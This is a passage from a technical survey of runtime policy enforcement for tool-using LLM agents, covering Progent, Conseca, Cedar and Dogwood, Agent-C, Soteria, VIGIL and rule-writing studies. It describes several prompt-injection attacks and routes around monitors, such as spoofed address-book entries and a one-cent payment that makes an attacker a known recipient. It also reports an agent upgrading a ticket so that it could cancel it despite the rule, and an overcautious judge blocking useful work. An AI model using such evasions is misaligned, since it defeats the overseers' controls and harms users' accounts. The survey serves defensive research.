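Rules about tool arguments seem worth adding. With the tool filter, which removes whole tools before the task begins, agents completed fewer AgentDojo tasks and more attacks succeeded than with Progent. Other models also wrote decent policies, and attack success was below 5% for every model tested.

Three other attacks targeted the updater itself. One added a reminder to update the policy and permit the necessary tools. These attacks raised the attack success rate only marginally, even when every policy expansion was approved. That is encouraging, but a real attacker would try more than three kinds of attack.

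GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer agent may benefit less from Progent. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

### Fixing the policy before the task begins

A simpler way to keep an attacker from changing the policy is to never update it. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google prototype in which a model writes a policy once, before the agent reads anything untrusted. The model sees the user's request, the tool documentation and some trusted context the developer has chosen, such as the user's name and the addresses in their mailbox.

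In one example, Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and reply to any that are urgent. The model's policy comes to this:

```
send_email:    allowed if the sender is alice,
               the recipient has a work.com address,
               and the subject contains "urgent"
delete_email:  never allowed
```

The model also writes a reason for each rule, which a person can check against the rule. Ordinary code then enforces the policy, so a prompt injection the agent reads later can't change the policy.

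The three conditions on `send_email` aren't equally strong. A hijacked agent can't get around the rule about recipients, but it writes the subject line itself and can put "urgent" in any email.

Tsai and Bagdasarian ran 20 office tasks, such as backing up important files by email, five times each.

| Policy | Tasks completed, of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 |
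| Fixed: nothing that changes data | 0.0 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |

The security test used one planted email, which asked the agent to forward messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one in which the user had told the agent to do what its urgent emails asked. The permissive fixed policy completed about as many tasks as Conseca but didn't block the forwarding. Because the test used only one planted email, it is more a demonstration than a measurement of security. Progent with updates switched off has a similar design, and its 2.5% on AgentDojo is a better guide to what one fixed, model-written policy can do.

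Conseca sets permissions before the agent has seen the data. If Alice says "do what my manager's email asks", the model writing the policy can't predict which tools the agent will need. A broad policy leaves room for an attack, while a narrow one could stop the agent from finishing the task. Progent handles this by asking for approval partway through.

The developer's choice of trusted context also matters. The prototype trusts file names and email addresses, and Tsai and Bagdasarian admit that an address can be long enough to contain instructions. The name of an attachment that Alice has saved can contain them too. Trusting less context would close this gap, but it would also give the model less information. For example, the model couldn't limit email to `myteam@work.com` if it didn't know that the address existed.

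### Cedar, a general authorisation language

Companies already have languages for specifying which employee may open which file. Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed one of them, Cedar, for ordinary applications and has since applied it to agents. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the AWS platform for running agents, passes tool calls through a gateway that checks each one against a set of Cedar policies. This feature became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

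A Cedar policy specifies a principal (who is asking), an action (here, the tool) and a resource (here, the gateway), followed by any further conditions. The bank's approved list might look like this:

```
permit (
    principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank___transfer",
    resource
) when {
    ["Northside Plumbing", "City Water"].contains(context.input.to)
};
```

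Cedar refuses any request that no `permit` policy matches, and a matching `forbid` policy overrides every `permit`. The order of the policies makes no difference. These principles are much the same as Progent's, but Cedar can only allow or deny a request. The policy above would refuse the payment to Harbor Roofing, and the bank would have to build a separate step to ask Dana.

An advantage of Cedar is that its policies can check who the user is. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out that facts about the user can come from their login token, which the model can't alter, while the tool's arguments come from the model. The bank could require the account number in `read_account` to match the one in Dana's token. Then an agent that had skipped the identity check still couldn't read anyone else's account.

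When an agent requests the list of tools, the gateway also leaves out any that the policies would refuse regardless of the arguments. It has no control over tools that the agent reaches by another route.

Administrators usually write these policies for an agent's whole job rather than for each request. If Dana asks only for her balance, the policy above still lets the assistant pay the plumber. A Progent task policy would be closer to least privilege, but here no model decides on permissions while the agent is working, so an injection can't trick one into changing them.

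### Checking Cedar policies for mistakes

In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) left general loops and side effects out of their policy language so that a program could translate any valid policy into formulas for an SMT solver. The translation is sound and complete, so the solver can compare two policies without missing a real difference or reporting a false one. In their tests, translating and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average. They proved the main properties of the design in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

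AgentCore runs this analysis when somebody writes a policy or attaches one to a gateway. It can find a rule that never applies, such as one that requires a customer to be in both the Gold and the Platinum tier. It can also find a rule that always applies, or a `forbid` that cancels out a `permit`.

The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy, as Progent's solver does. AWS gives the example of a shop whose agent offers bulk discounts on orders of 50 items or more, unless the order includes limited-edition products. An administrator then narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. This loosens the policy even though it adds a condition, because an order for 73 limited-edition items used to be refused a discount and now gets one. The analysis reports that the new version is more permissive. AgentCore provides this information to an administrator editing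 the rules, whereas Progent uses the same kind of comparison to control a model's changes during a task.

A consistent policy can still be wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a refund limit of "$500 or less", but its example policy uses the condition `context.input.amount < 500`, which blocks a refund of exactly $500. A solver that checks policies for contradictions would not detect this mistake.

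AgentCore can also use a model to draft a policy from a plain-English description, and run the drafts through the same checks. In December 2026, AWS announced a preview of Greenlight, another service that keeps agents within rules a company sets (Faisal, 2026, *AWS re:Invent*).

### Adding up past transfers

Plain Cedar looks at one request at a time, so it has the same trouble with the daily limit as Progent. In late July 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose conditions can refer to earlier calls. A slightly shortened version of Rule 3 would be:

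```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank___transfer",
    resource
) when temporal {
    exists (spent: Long).
      (sum dollars for (dollars: Long), (moment: Timepoint).
        where (formerly within 24h
          (AgentCore::Action::"Bank___transfer"::request{
              eventResource: resource,
              input.to: context.input.to,
              input.amount: dollars } && tp(moment)))) == spent
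      && spent > 500
};
```

This adds up the amounts requested for the same recipient over the past 24 hours, including the current request, and refuses the transfer if the total is over $500. After a $300 payment to the plumber, it would refuse one for $250.

The word `request` matters because a version with `response` would count only finished transfers. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent that makes three $2,000 transfers at once under a $5,000 cap. None has finished when the others arrive, so a policy that counts responses allows all three, while one that counts requests refuses the third.

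Policies with these conditions give up Cedar's automated analysis. Checking them can also take longer as the history grows, InfoQ notes.

The total covers only one session. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that the caller chooses the session ID and can reset the total by starting a new session, so the $300 that Dana sent at breakfast counts only if the bank's software uses the same ID all day. Even then, an administrator can accidentally reset the total by adding or changing a temporal policy. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, AgentCore responds to such a change by invalidating the open sessions, and the next session starts with an empty history. Dana could then send the plumber another $500, unless the bank also checked the limit in its own ledger.

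## How can a language enforce the order of an agent's actions?

Dogwood extends Cedar to cover sequences of tool calls. Agent-C, from Kamath and colleagues at the University of Illinois, has built-in support for rules about order. An SMT solver checks every tool call against the developer's rules before the call runs.

### Five predicates

Agent-C has five predicates about tool calls. In this table, P and Q are tools, and a "matching" call is one whose arguments meet the developer's conditions.

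| Predicate | What it requires |
|---|---|
| `Before(P, Q)` | Every matching call to P has an earlier matching call to Q |
| `After(P, Q)` | Every matching call to P has a later matching call to Q |
| `Seq(P, Q)` | The trace contains a matching call to P and, later, one to Q |
| `Forall(P)` | Every call to P meets the condition |
| `Exists(P)` | At least one call to P meets the condition |

`Before(read_account, verify_user)` allows a session in which the agent takes neither action, but `Seq(verify_user, read_account)` requires the agent to take both.

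Developers can combine predicates with "and", "or" and "not", but Kamath and colleagues warn that a chain of `Before` rules can forbid more than intended. Suppose a bank wants its agent to check a fraud list, then look up the exchange rate, then make a foreign transfer. One rule could require a rate lookup before each transfer, and another could require a fraud check before each rate lookup. Together they enforce the right order, but they also stop the agent from looking up a rate without a fraud check, even when the customer only wants to know the rate.

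A condition can use `output()` to refer to an earlier call's result and `state()` to refer to a fact in a tool's own data. Agent-C gets these facts from the tool developers' lookup functions just before it checks a call. For example, the shop in τ-bench sends refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The Agent-C condition is:

```
state(payment_method_same(order_id, payment)) == true
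|| contains(payment, "gift_card")
```

The function looks up the order in the shop's database because the trace may not show how the customer paid. The second line is looser than the written policy because it accepts any payment ID that contains "gift_card". The tool or another rule has to reject a gift card that doesn't exist or belongs to somebody else.

A `sent_today` function could do the same job for the bank's daily limit.

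### Rule 1 as a formula

In Agent-C, the bank's rule about verifying users looks like this:

```
before(
    read_account(user=u), True,
    f:verify_user(name=.*, zip=.*),
    output(f) == u
)
```

`True` makes the rule apply to every account read. The pattern `.*` accepts any name and postcode, and `f` labels the verification so that the last line can refer to its output.

Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". Let T_t be the tool that the agent calls at step t, x_t the call's arguments and y_t its output. The rule becomes

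∀t. T_t = read_account ⇒ ∃t′. (t′ < t ∧ T_t′ = verify_user ∧ y_t′ = x_t.user).

In words, whenever the agent reads an account, `verify_user` must have returned the same user at some earlier step. Here is a trace to check:

```
1  verify_user(name="Dana Reyes", zip="60614")  -> 4471
2  read_account(user=4471)                      -> (proposed)
```

Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace, turns each event into a fact, and gives the facts and the formula to Z3, an SMT solver. Step 2 is an account read, so the formula requires a suitable earlier step. Step 1 meets this requirement because its tool is `verify_user` and its output is 4471. Z3 finds that the facts and the formula can be true together, so the call runs.

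Suppose the model's call is for user 5902 instead. Step 1 is still the only earlier step, and its output doesn't match. Nothing that happens later can change step 1, so Z3 finds that the facts contradict the rule, and Agent-C rejects the call.

The variable t is a position in the trace, not a clock time, so a rule such as "verified within the last half hour" would need a state query that reads a clock.

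### Obligations that are still open

Let τ be the trace so far and Ψ the policy. Kamath and colleagues define the trace as compliant if

⟦τ⟧ ∧ ⟦Ψ⟧ is satisfiable,

where the double brackets stand for the translation into logic. This means that the session could still continue and end in at least one way that satisfies every rule. They considered requiring every possible continuation to satisfy the policy, but that would be too strict. A forbidden call could follow almost any trace, even if the agent never makes one.

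For Rule 1 the choice makes little difference, because an account read depends only on the past. It matters a great deal for `After`. Suppose the bank wants its audit team to get a notice of every transfer:

```
After(transfer(amount=a), True,
      send_email(to=r), r == "audit@bank.example")
```

When the agent has sent $300 but no notice, the trace is compliant, because the agent could still send the notice. It stays compliant no matter how many other calls the agent makes first.

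When the model writes its final answer, Agent-C adds an event called `End_safe`, which no tool call can follow, and runs the solver again. If the agent has sent the notice, the session ends normally. Otherwise, no continuation can satisfy the rule, and the session ends with `End_error`. By then the money has already been transferred, and the audit team has not been notified. In the published algorithm, Agent-C then returns an empty answer without asking the model to send the missing notice.

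Considering possible continuations does help when rules conflict. Suppose an administrator adds a `Forall` rule that limits email to Dana's own address. After any transfer, the agent could no longer satisfy both rules, so Agent-C would refuse the transfer itself. A monitor that checked only past events would allow the transfer and detect the conflict only when the agent tried to send the notice.

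An `After` rule can specify the later call's arguments but not its output, so a rule that requires sending a notice is satisfied even if the notice bounces. More generally, Kamath and colleagues exclude rules that depend on a result that has not arrived yet, because Agent-C could otherwise approve a call whose result then breaks the policy.

### Getting an allowed call from the model

With an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, Agent-C can intervene while the model is writing. It uses a grammar to separate the tool's name from each argument:

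1. The model writes the name of a tool.
2. It writes the arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text in place of a number, Agent-C deletes that argument and the model writes it again.
3. When the call is complete, Agent-C runs the state queries and the solver.
4. If the call is compliant, it runs. If not, Agent-C deletes everything back to the tool's name, and the model starts the call again. A penalty makes it less likely to repeat the rejected text.

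With a closed model, Agent-C must wait for the complete call, and if the call is forbidden, it resends the whole prompt. The published algorithm adds no explanation to the repeated prompt. Kamath and colleagues ran Claude at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, so the model may well have generated the same forbidden call several times.

Both versions have a limited number of tries. When the tries run out, Agent-C generates a call to `emit_error`, a tool that only adds a message with possible reasons for the failure to the model's input. The agent then continues and can try something else.

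Kamath and colleagues compared backtracking with asking again, using the same small model, Qwen3-8B, for both. Asking again used 31% more input tokens and 67% more output tokens than backtracking on retail tasks, and 68% and 117% more on airline tasks. Its utility was also lower, by 5.6 percentage points on retail and 2.5 on airline. Conformance was 100% with both methods.

Some formulas about strings and numbers are too hard for the solver to settle within its two-minute limit. Agent-C accepts a call only if the solver returns "satisfiable", so a timeout may block a harmless call but won't let a forbidden one through.

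### The soundness theorem and its assumptions

Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C keeps a compliant trace compliant. If τ ⊢ Ψ means that trace τ is compliant with policy Ψ, and τ :: c is the trace with call c added, the theorem is

if τ ⊢ Ψ and Agent-C returns the call c, then (τ :: c) ⊢ Ψ.

The proof is that the algorithm returns a call from the model only after the solver has found it compliant, and that no rule mentions `emit_error`. A further theorem extends this result to whole sessions, so every session that ends with `End_safe` satisfies the policy, but it does not cover sessions that end with `End_error`.

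The theorem applies only to Ψ as written, so a refund to another customer's gift card is not a violation if Ψ allows it. The theorem also assumes that the state queries return correct answers. If `payment_method_same` has a bug, the solver can get a false input and produce a wrong result even though its logic is correct.

The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that no other process changes the tools' data. It fails whenever Dana sends money from her phone between Agent-C's query and the agent's transfer. A commit guard in the database is safer, but not always enough. Zheng and colleagues tested a command that deletes a file only if nothing refers to it. When another process was partway through adding a reference, the command could not detect the unfinished change and deleted the file in all 100 trials. The errors disappeared when both processes had to take the same lock first,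 which added about 0.2 milliseconds. So the bank's phone app and its agent would both need to take the same lock on Dana's daily total.

### Results on customer service tasks

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, three times each. They compared it with AgentSpec, with the model judge DynaGuard, and with an agent that had the policy only in its prompt. As before, utility counts only tasks the agent completed without breaking a rule.

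| Model | Guard | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
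| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | None | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |

The theorem predicts the 100% figures, so they mainly show that the software works as designed. Utility is more informative, because a monitor could reach perfect conformance by blocking everything. Agent-C raised utility over the unguarded agent for every model, including two smaller versions of Qwen3. It also beat AgentSpec in five of the six comparisons, all except Qwen3-32B on airline tasks. DynaGuard cut retail utility by more than half, so for this model the judge seems to have prevented a lot of useful work.

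Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 adversarial test cases for each domain, in which the customer pushes for something the policy forbids. Harm is the share of these cases in which the customer gets it.

| Model | Guard | Retail conformance | Retail harm | Airline conformance | Airline harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 70.6% | 13.7% | 84.3% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 66.7% | 19.6% | 90.2% | 0% |
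| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 98.0% | 2.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 23.5% | 29.4% | 47.1% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | None | 70.6% | 3.9% | 78.4% | 2.0% |

With Agent-C, conformance was 100% and harm was zero for every model. The sets are small, so a single case moves a figure by 5.9 points. Claude's 29.4% is 5 cases out of 17. It broke some rule in 13 of them, but usually without giving the customer what they were after. (The paper's abstract gives Claude's unguarded conformance as 77.4%, which pools the ordinary and adversarial cases.)

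These models all date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them, so the absolute numbers for unguarded agents are out of date. The comparison between guards may hold up better.

The comparison with AgentSpec also needs care, because Kamath and colleagues translated the policies into AgentSpec themselves. They report that AgentSpec failed to enforce the limits on cancelling flights and to make the agent authenticate users first, but its Python predicates should be able to enforce both rules. The gap probably has more to do with how hard it is to write such rules correctly in AgentSpec than with what the language can express.

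Agent-C makes tasks take longer. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average under Agent-C, compared with 333 with no guard, 409 with AgentSpec and 494 with DynaGuard. Some of the extra time may have gone into useful work, since the agent completed about twice as many tasks with Agent-C as with no guard. DynaGuard also needed about 12 GB more graphics memory than Agent-C, because it runs a second model.

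### Checking a whole plan before it runs

A monitor that checks each call separately can leave an agent halfway through a task with no permitted way to finish. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a plan, which is verified before any tool runs.

In Soteria, each tool has a contract consisting of a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the result. The policy rules cover the order of calls, as in Agent-C, and also where values come from. For example, one airline rule requires a refund amount to derive from an earlier lookup of the reservation.

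A plan is a small program with branches. This one, slightly simplified, is for cancelling a reservation:

```
LOOKUP:  resv = call(Get-Resv, rid)             -> AGE
AGE:     hrs = call(Hours-Diff, resv.ts, time)  -> RULES
RULES:   if hrs <= 24                           -> CANCEL
         else                                   -> NOT_PERMITTED
CANCEL:  call(Cancel-Resv, rid, reason)         -> DONE
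```

The airline also requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip, and this plan never does. Dafny, a program verifier, examines every path through the plan and rejects it. Dafny also checks that each call will meet its tool's precondition and that the plan can't get stuck. When a plan fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to eight times. If no plan passes every check, Soteria uses the best partly verified one.

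Soteria also has a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds, so the model only has to combine them. In one test, 65 of 68 plans passed with the library and 38 of 60 without it.

The model may still depart from the plan, so a runtime monitor checks each call against the rules and blocks any violation. The model can then try an alternative from the plan. Verifying the plan also helps with obligations such as the audit notice, because a plan that transfers money without sending the notice would fail. If the agent skips the notice anyway, Soteria detects the omission only at the end of the task, as Agent-C does.

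He and colleagues tested Soteria on 164 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench and 43 tasks with files and documents from the Toolathlon benchmark. They compared it with an unguarded agent, a model judge, AgentSpec, and a monitor that checks contracts at runtime. This table gives the share of tasks completed without a violation.

| Model | Airline, best alternative | Airline, Soteria | Retail, best alternative | Retail, Soteria |
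|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% | 62.0% | 38.6% | 45.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 90.4% |

Soteria recorded no violations in any of these runs or on Toolathlon, where it completed between 9.3% and 18.6% of the tasks. Without a guard, even Opus 4.6, a stronger model, broke a rule in 18% of airline tasks and 12% of retail tasks.

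The largest gain was for Opus on retail tasks, and it had little to do with safety. In 23 tasks without a plan, Opus looked up everything it needed and then handed the customer to a human instead of making the change. A plan that specified which change to make, and when, fixed this.

The perfect conformance depended on the runtime monitor. When He and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini with verified plans and sub-plans but no monitor, conformance on airline tasks was 80%. Adding the monitor raised conformance to 100% and the share of tasks completed without a violation from 50% to 60%. They did not test the monitor without a plan, so it's hard to tell how much the planning adds.

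In a repeat of the airline test, with five runs on GPT-5.4-mini and three planning retries instead of eight, Soteria completed 50.8% of tasks without a violation and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference that could be chance. AgentSpec's conformance was 91.2%. Two teams, Kamath's and He's, have now failed to get AgentSpec to 100%, but both wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves and were building a rival to it. He and colleagues also corrected some rules and added others while auditing their results, and Soteria's perfect score is against the revised rules.

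Planning is expensive in a conversation because Soteria makes a new plan each time the customer replies. An airline task with Opus cost $0.80 with Soteria, compared with $0.32 without a guard. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, Soteria was cheaper, at $0.43 compared with $0.97.

One of the airline runs shows how an agent can evade a rule about order. A customer's ticket was not eligible for cancellation, so the unguarded agent upgraded it to business class, which is eligible, and then cancelled it. The benchmark gave this full credit, but He and colleagues consider it a workaround that the policy does not permit. Their own formal rule would probably allow it too, because the rule requires an earlier lookup that shows business class, and the agent could get one by looking up the reservation again after the upgrade.

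### Taking the rules from an agent's skills

Many agents now use skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that companies publish for particular jobs. A skill's instructions often include rules, such as validating a file before passing it on, but usually nothing enforces them. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns these rules into formal ones and checks them against the agent's trace.

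VIGIL has six basic forms of rule. The examples here are for the bank.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Absence | The agent never deletes a transaction record |
| Precedence | The agent reads an account only after verifying the user |
| Response | An audit notice follows every transfer |
| Bounded response | The notice comes within the next three events |
| Resolution | The agent validates the final version of a report, but not necessarily the drafts |
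| Until | After a failed identity check, the agent reads no accounts until a check succeeds |

Precedence and response correspond to Agent-C's `Before` and `After`. A variable can tie two events to the same value, which matters in Li and colleagues' main example, where an agent processes video from a moving car to find other moving objects. The agent estimates the camera's motion, uses the estimate to produce an image mask, and validates the mask. The skill's rules also require it to validate the estimate before using it. If a rule required only "a validation", validating the mask could be counted as validating the estimate. VIGIL's rule requires the agent to validate the same file it later uses.

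A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, drafts the formal rules from the skill's text. It may use only actions, argument names and values that appear in the agent's trace, and ordinary code rejects any draft that uses anything else. The Z3 solver then checks whether the trace satisfies each rule and identifies any event that violates one.

Agent-C checks whether the trace so far could still end up satisfying the rule, whereas VIGIL treats the trace as complete and checks whether it satisfies the rule now. If the trace contains no validation, VIGIL treats validation as not having happened. This lets VIGIL block calls that violate precedence rules. A response rule would fail as soon as the agent made a transfer, before the agent could take the required follow-up action, so VIGIL checks response rules only after the run ends.

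On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL caught 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. The solver's answers are exact, so the errors presumably come from translating the skill's text into rules and the agent's raw commands into events. VIGIL also can't monitor what happens inside a script that the agent runs as a single command.

Li and colleagues then applied VIGIL to 216 runs of published skills and confirmed violations in 34. One violation exposed a fault in how NVIDIA's skills work together, which the company acknowledged. The researchers replaced external commands with stand-ins that only logged each request, so the study shows that VIGIL can find violations but not how an agent behaves after VIGIL blocks it.

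### When the trace leaves out what a rule needs

Agent-C's customer service rules were specific to a shop and an airline. It would be convenient to have a few general rules that worked for any agent. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tried five, each requiring an approval before a risky type of action:

- deleting something
- switching off a protection
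- moving money
- sending data out
- changing a device or its settings

They used recorded traces rather than live agents, and replayed them through MonPoly, an existing monitor for a temporal logic that can also express time limits. The traces came from AgentDojo and from STAC, a set of 483 attacks in which each step looks harmless but the steps together cause harm.

| Recorded runs | Share on which a rule fired |
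|---|---|
| STAC attacks | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo runs with no attack | 29.3% |

A monitor that interrupts almost a third of legitimate runs would be hard to use. The rate was much higher on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where a rule fired on 79.2% of runs with no attack.

Rules about order look weak on AgentDojo because of the benchmark's design, not the temporal logic. The user gives one instruction at the start and never speaks again, so no run contains an approval. A rule that requires approval before a payment therefore flags every payment, and Kekatos and colleagues note that a simple keyword filter would have given the same results. In τ-bench, 52.5% of recorded conversations contain a user's explicit permission before the agent changes anything, which is probably one reason rules about order look so much better there.

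A more specific rule for the banking tasks fires on a transfer only if the recipient has never appeared in a recipient or sender field in the user's account data. Compared with the general rule about moving money, it cut false alarms from 11 to 6 of 25 runs, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%.

But this rule relies on the trace, which an attacker can write to. Kekatos and colleagues added a one-line fake address book entry for the attacker to each flagged run. The rule then accepted the attacker as a known recipient in 94% of cases. They fixed this by counting a recipient as known only if a lookup made by the agent had returned the name. None of the fake entries worked after that, and the rule caught as many attacks as before.

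The fix would not protect Dana from the attacker who sent her one cent. That payment is real, so the attacker's account appears as a sender when the agent looks up her transactions, and the rule would treat it as known. The bank's approved list is safer, because nobody can get onto it just by sending Dana money.

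## Who writes the rules, and do they say what was meant?

The bank's approved list protects Dana only if somebody turns it into a correct rule. A monitor enforces a wrong formula as reliably as a correct one.

### Two vague phrases in Rule 4

Rule 4 forbids sending account data to an unapproved address. A clerk would know roughly what that means, but a developer has to decide what counts as account data. Suppose the assistant has read Dana's balance of $2,140 and is about to email her plumber. Here are three possible definitions, applied to three emails.

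| Email to the plumber | Text copied from the account | Anything written after the account read | Anything that reveals what is in the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My balance is $2,140" | Block | Block | Block |
| "I have a little over two thousand" | Allow | Block | Block |
| "Is Friday at 3 still OK?" | Allow | Block | Allow |

The last column is probably what the bank meant, but nobody knows how to write a predicate that tests for it reliably. The other two columns are easy to write as predicates, but both give the wrong result for one of the emails.

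The word "unapproved" is no clearer. An address might count as approved because it is on the bank's list, because it is Dana's own address on file, or because Dana typed it into her request. If she asks the assistant to email her balance to her accountant, whose address isn't on the list, a rule based on the list blocks the email and a rule based on her request allows it. If approval means that Dana clicked "yes", the bank also has to decide whether one click covers one email or several.

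Choices like these can change the results a lot. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how often an unguarded agent broke the airline policy in τ²-bench, which requires the customer to confirm changes. If every change needs its own "yes", 66.3% of the agent's changes broke the policy. If one "yes" covers all the changes the agent has just announced, 36.8% did, in the same conversations.

Yu and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge a sample of calls against the clauses that their hand-written checker covered. The model and the checker disagreed on 77 of 159 calls. Of these disagreements, 43 came from different interpretations of the confirmation clause and 30 from factual errors by the model. The checker had missed three violations.

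### Rules written by a model

Writing formal rules takes skill and time, which is a reason to have a language model write them. Wang and colleagues tried this for AgentSpec with OpenAI o1, one of the strongest models at the time. They gave it a description of each agent and its tools, along with three example rules, and o1 wrote both the rules and the Python predicates. For the code and robot agents, they also showed it a tenth of the risky cases, then tested its rules on the rest.

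| Agent | Rules written | Risky cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 25 | 87.26% (589 of 675) |
| Household robot | 10 | 95.56% (215 of 225) |
| Self-driving car | 6 | 62.5% (5 of 8) |

(The counts for code and robots are worked out from the percentages and the number of cases left for testing.)

The paper is inconsistent about the precision and recall of these rules in the robot test. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of dangerous cases that set off an alarm. The abstract gives a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, but the body describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules caught, which is recall. Wang and colleagues add that they could calculate the 70.96% because the benchmark includes safe tasks, which would make it precision, since recall can be calculated without safe tasks. But they then attribute the 70.96% to missed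 hazards, which would make it recall.

My best guess is that the labels were swapped, since 215 correct alarms and 88 false ones give a precision of 70.96%. If so, the rules missed few hazards, but almost three in ten of their alarms were false.

Some of o1's rules were too narrow. A rule to protect critical configuration files covered only the files and folders named in its examples, so an agent could delete similar ones. Another was supposed to keep the car below 30 km/h in fog or rain, but applied the limit only in the fast lane. Other rules were too broad. Given a vague guideline against pouring liquids unsafely, o1 banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant. The hand-written rule checks what the robot is pouring onto.

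A test with only risky cases can't detect rules that are too broad, since a rule that blocked everything would score 100%. Two of the five driving successes came from a rule that stopped the car suddenly whenever an obstacle was within five metres. The rule prevented both collisions, but driving that way would be unpleasant and possibly dangerous.

Kamath and colleagues had better results with Agent-C. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rules for the retail tasks from the shop's written policy, the list of tools, the available state queries and one worked example. With a Qwen3-8B agent, Claude's rules gave 100% conformance and 42.11% utility, the same as the hand-written rules.

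However, these were ordinary tasks, in which customers rarely try anything that would expose a loose rule. Kamath and colleagues print a hand-written and a model-written version of one rule, and consider both correct. The rule requires the agent to identify a customer before it reads that customer's details. Both versions require an earlier lookup that found a user. The hand-written one also has the condition `u1 == output(f)`, so the agent may read only the details of the user that the lookup returned. The model's version accepts any ID once some lookup has succeeded, so unless another rule prevents it, the agent could identify one customer and then read another's details.

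The model also added six conditions, each requiring the agent to read the customer's details before a particular kind of change, such as cancelling an order. But it joined them with "or", so the agent has to satisfy only one, and together they rule out almost nothing. For example, an agent that never exchanges an item meets the condition about exchanges, so it could cancel an order without first reading the customer's details.

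### A test that most translations failed

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), calls specification the bottleneck in making agents safe. Its main evidence is a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a formal language were correct. These rates seem hard to reconcile with o1's 87%.

The benchmark *Planetarium* (Zuo and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can translate a description of a puzzle, such as rearranging stacks of blocks, into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) so that a planning program can solve it. GPT-4o's translations were valid PDDL 94.4% of the time but correct only 24.8% of the time, so about 70% were valid descriptions of the wrong puzzle.

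A PDDL translation has more parts that can be wrong than a typical safety rule, because it lists every object in the puzzle, every fact about the starting position and every goal. In a sample of puzzles from the same three domains, *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) counted an average of 13 starting facts and about 5 goals. If a model got each of these 18 items right 92.5% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole puzzle right only about a quarter of the time.

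The scoring is also stricter. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) distinguishes output that software can parse, output that a planner can solve, and output equivalent to the reference answer in structure and meaning. Planetarium's 24.8% counts only translations that are correct in meaning. Wang and colleagues instead counted how many risky cases the rules caught, so o1's ban on pouring could score well even though it isn't equivalent to the right rule.

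GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones probably translate better. Even with them, a rule that parses and runs may not match the bank's policy.

### Revising rules from labelled traces

One remedy is to correct the rules as their mistakes are found. AutoSpec, from Ma and colleagues, starts with rules written by experts and traces that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It finds the traces that the rules misclassify, proposes changes to the rules, keeps the best one, and repeats until no change helps. A change can add or remove a condition, add an exception, or add a new rule.

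AutoSpec uses inductive logic programming, a method of learning logical rules from examples, to choose how to change a rule. In Ma and colleagues' example, the starting rule flags any program that makes a network call. It wrongly flags nine safe scripts that use a package manager to download software, so AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. The rule also misses a program that steals credentials, because the `net_call` predicate doesn't detect the command that program uses to reach the network.

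For the next revision, AutoSpec compares the missed program with safe scripts that the rule had flagged:

| Trace | `net_call` | `reads_cred` | `ext_host` | `is_pkg_mgr` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
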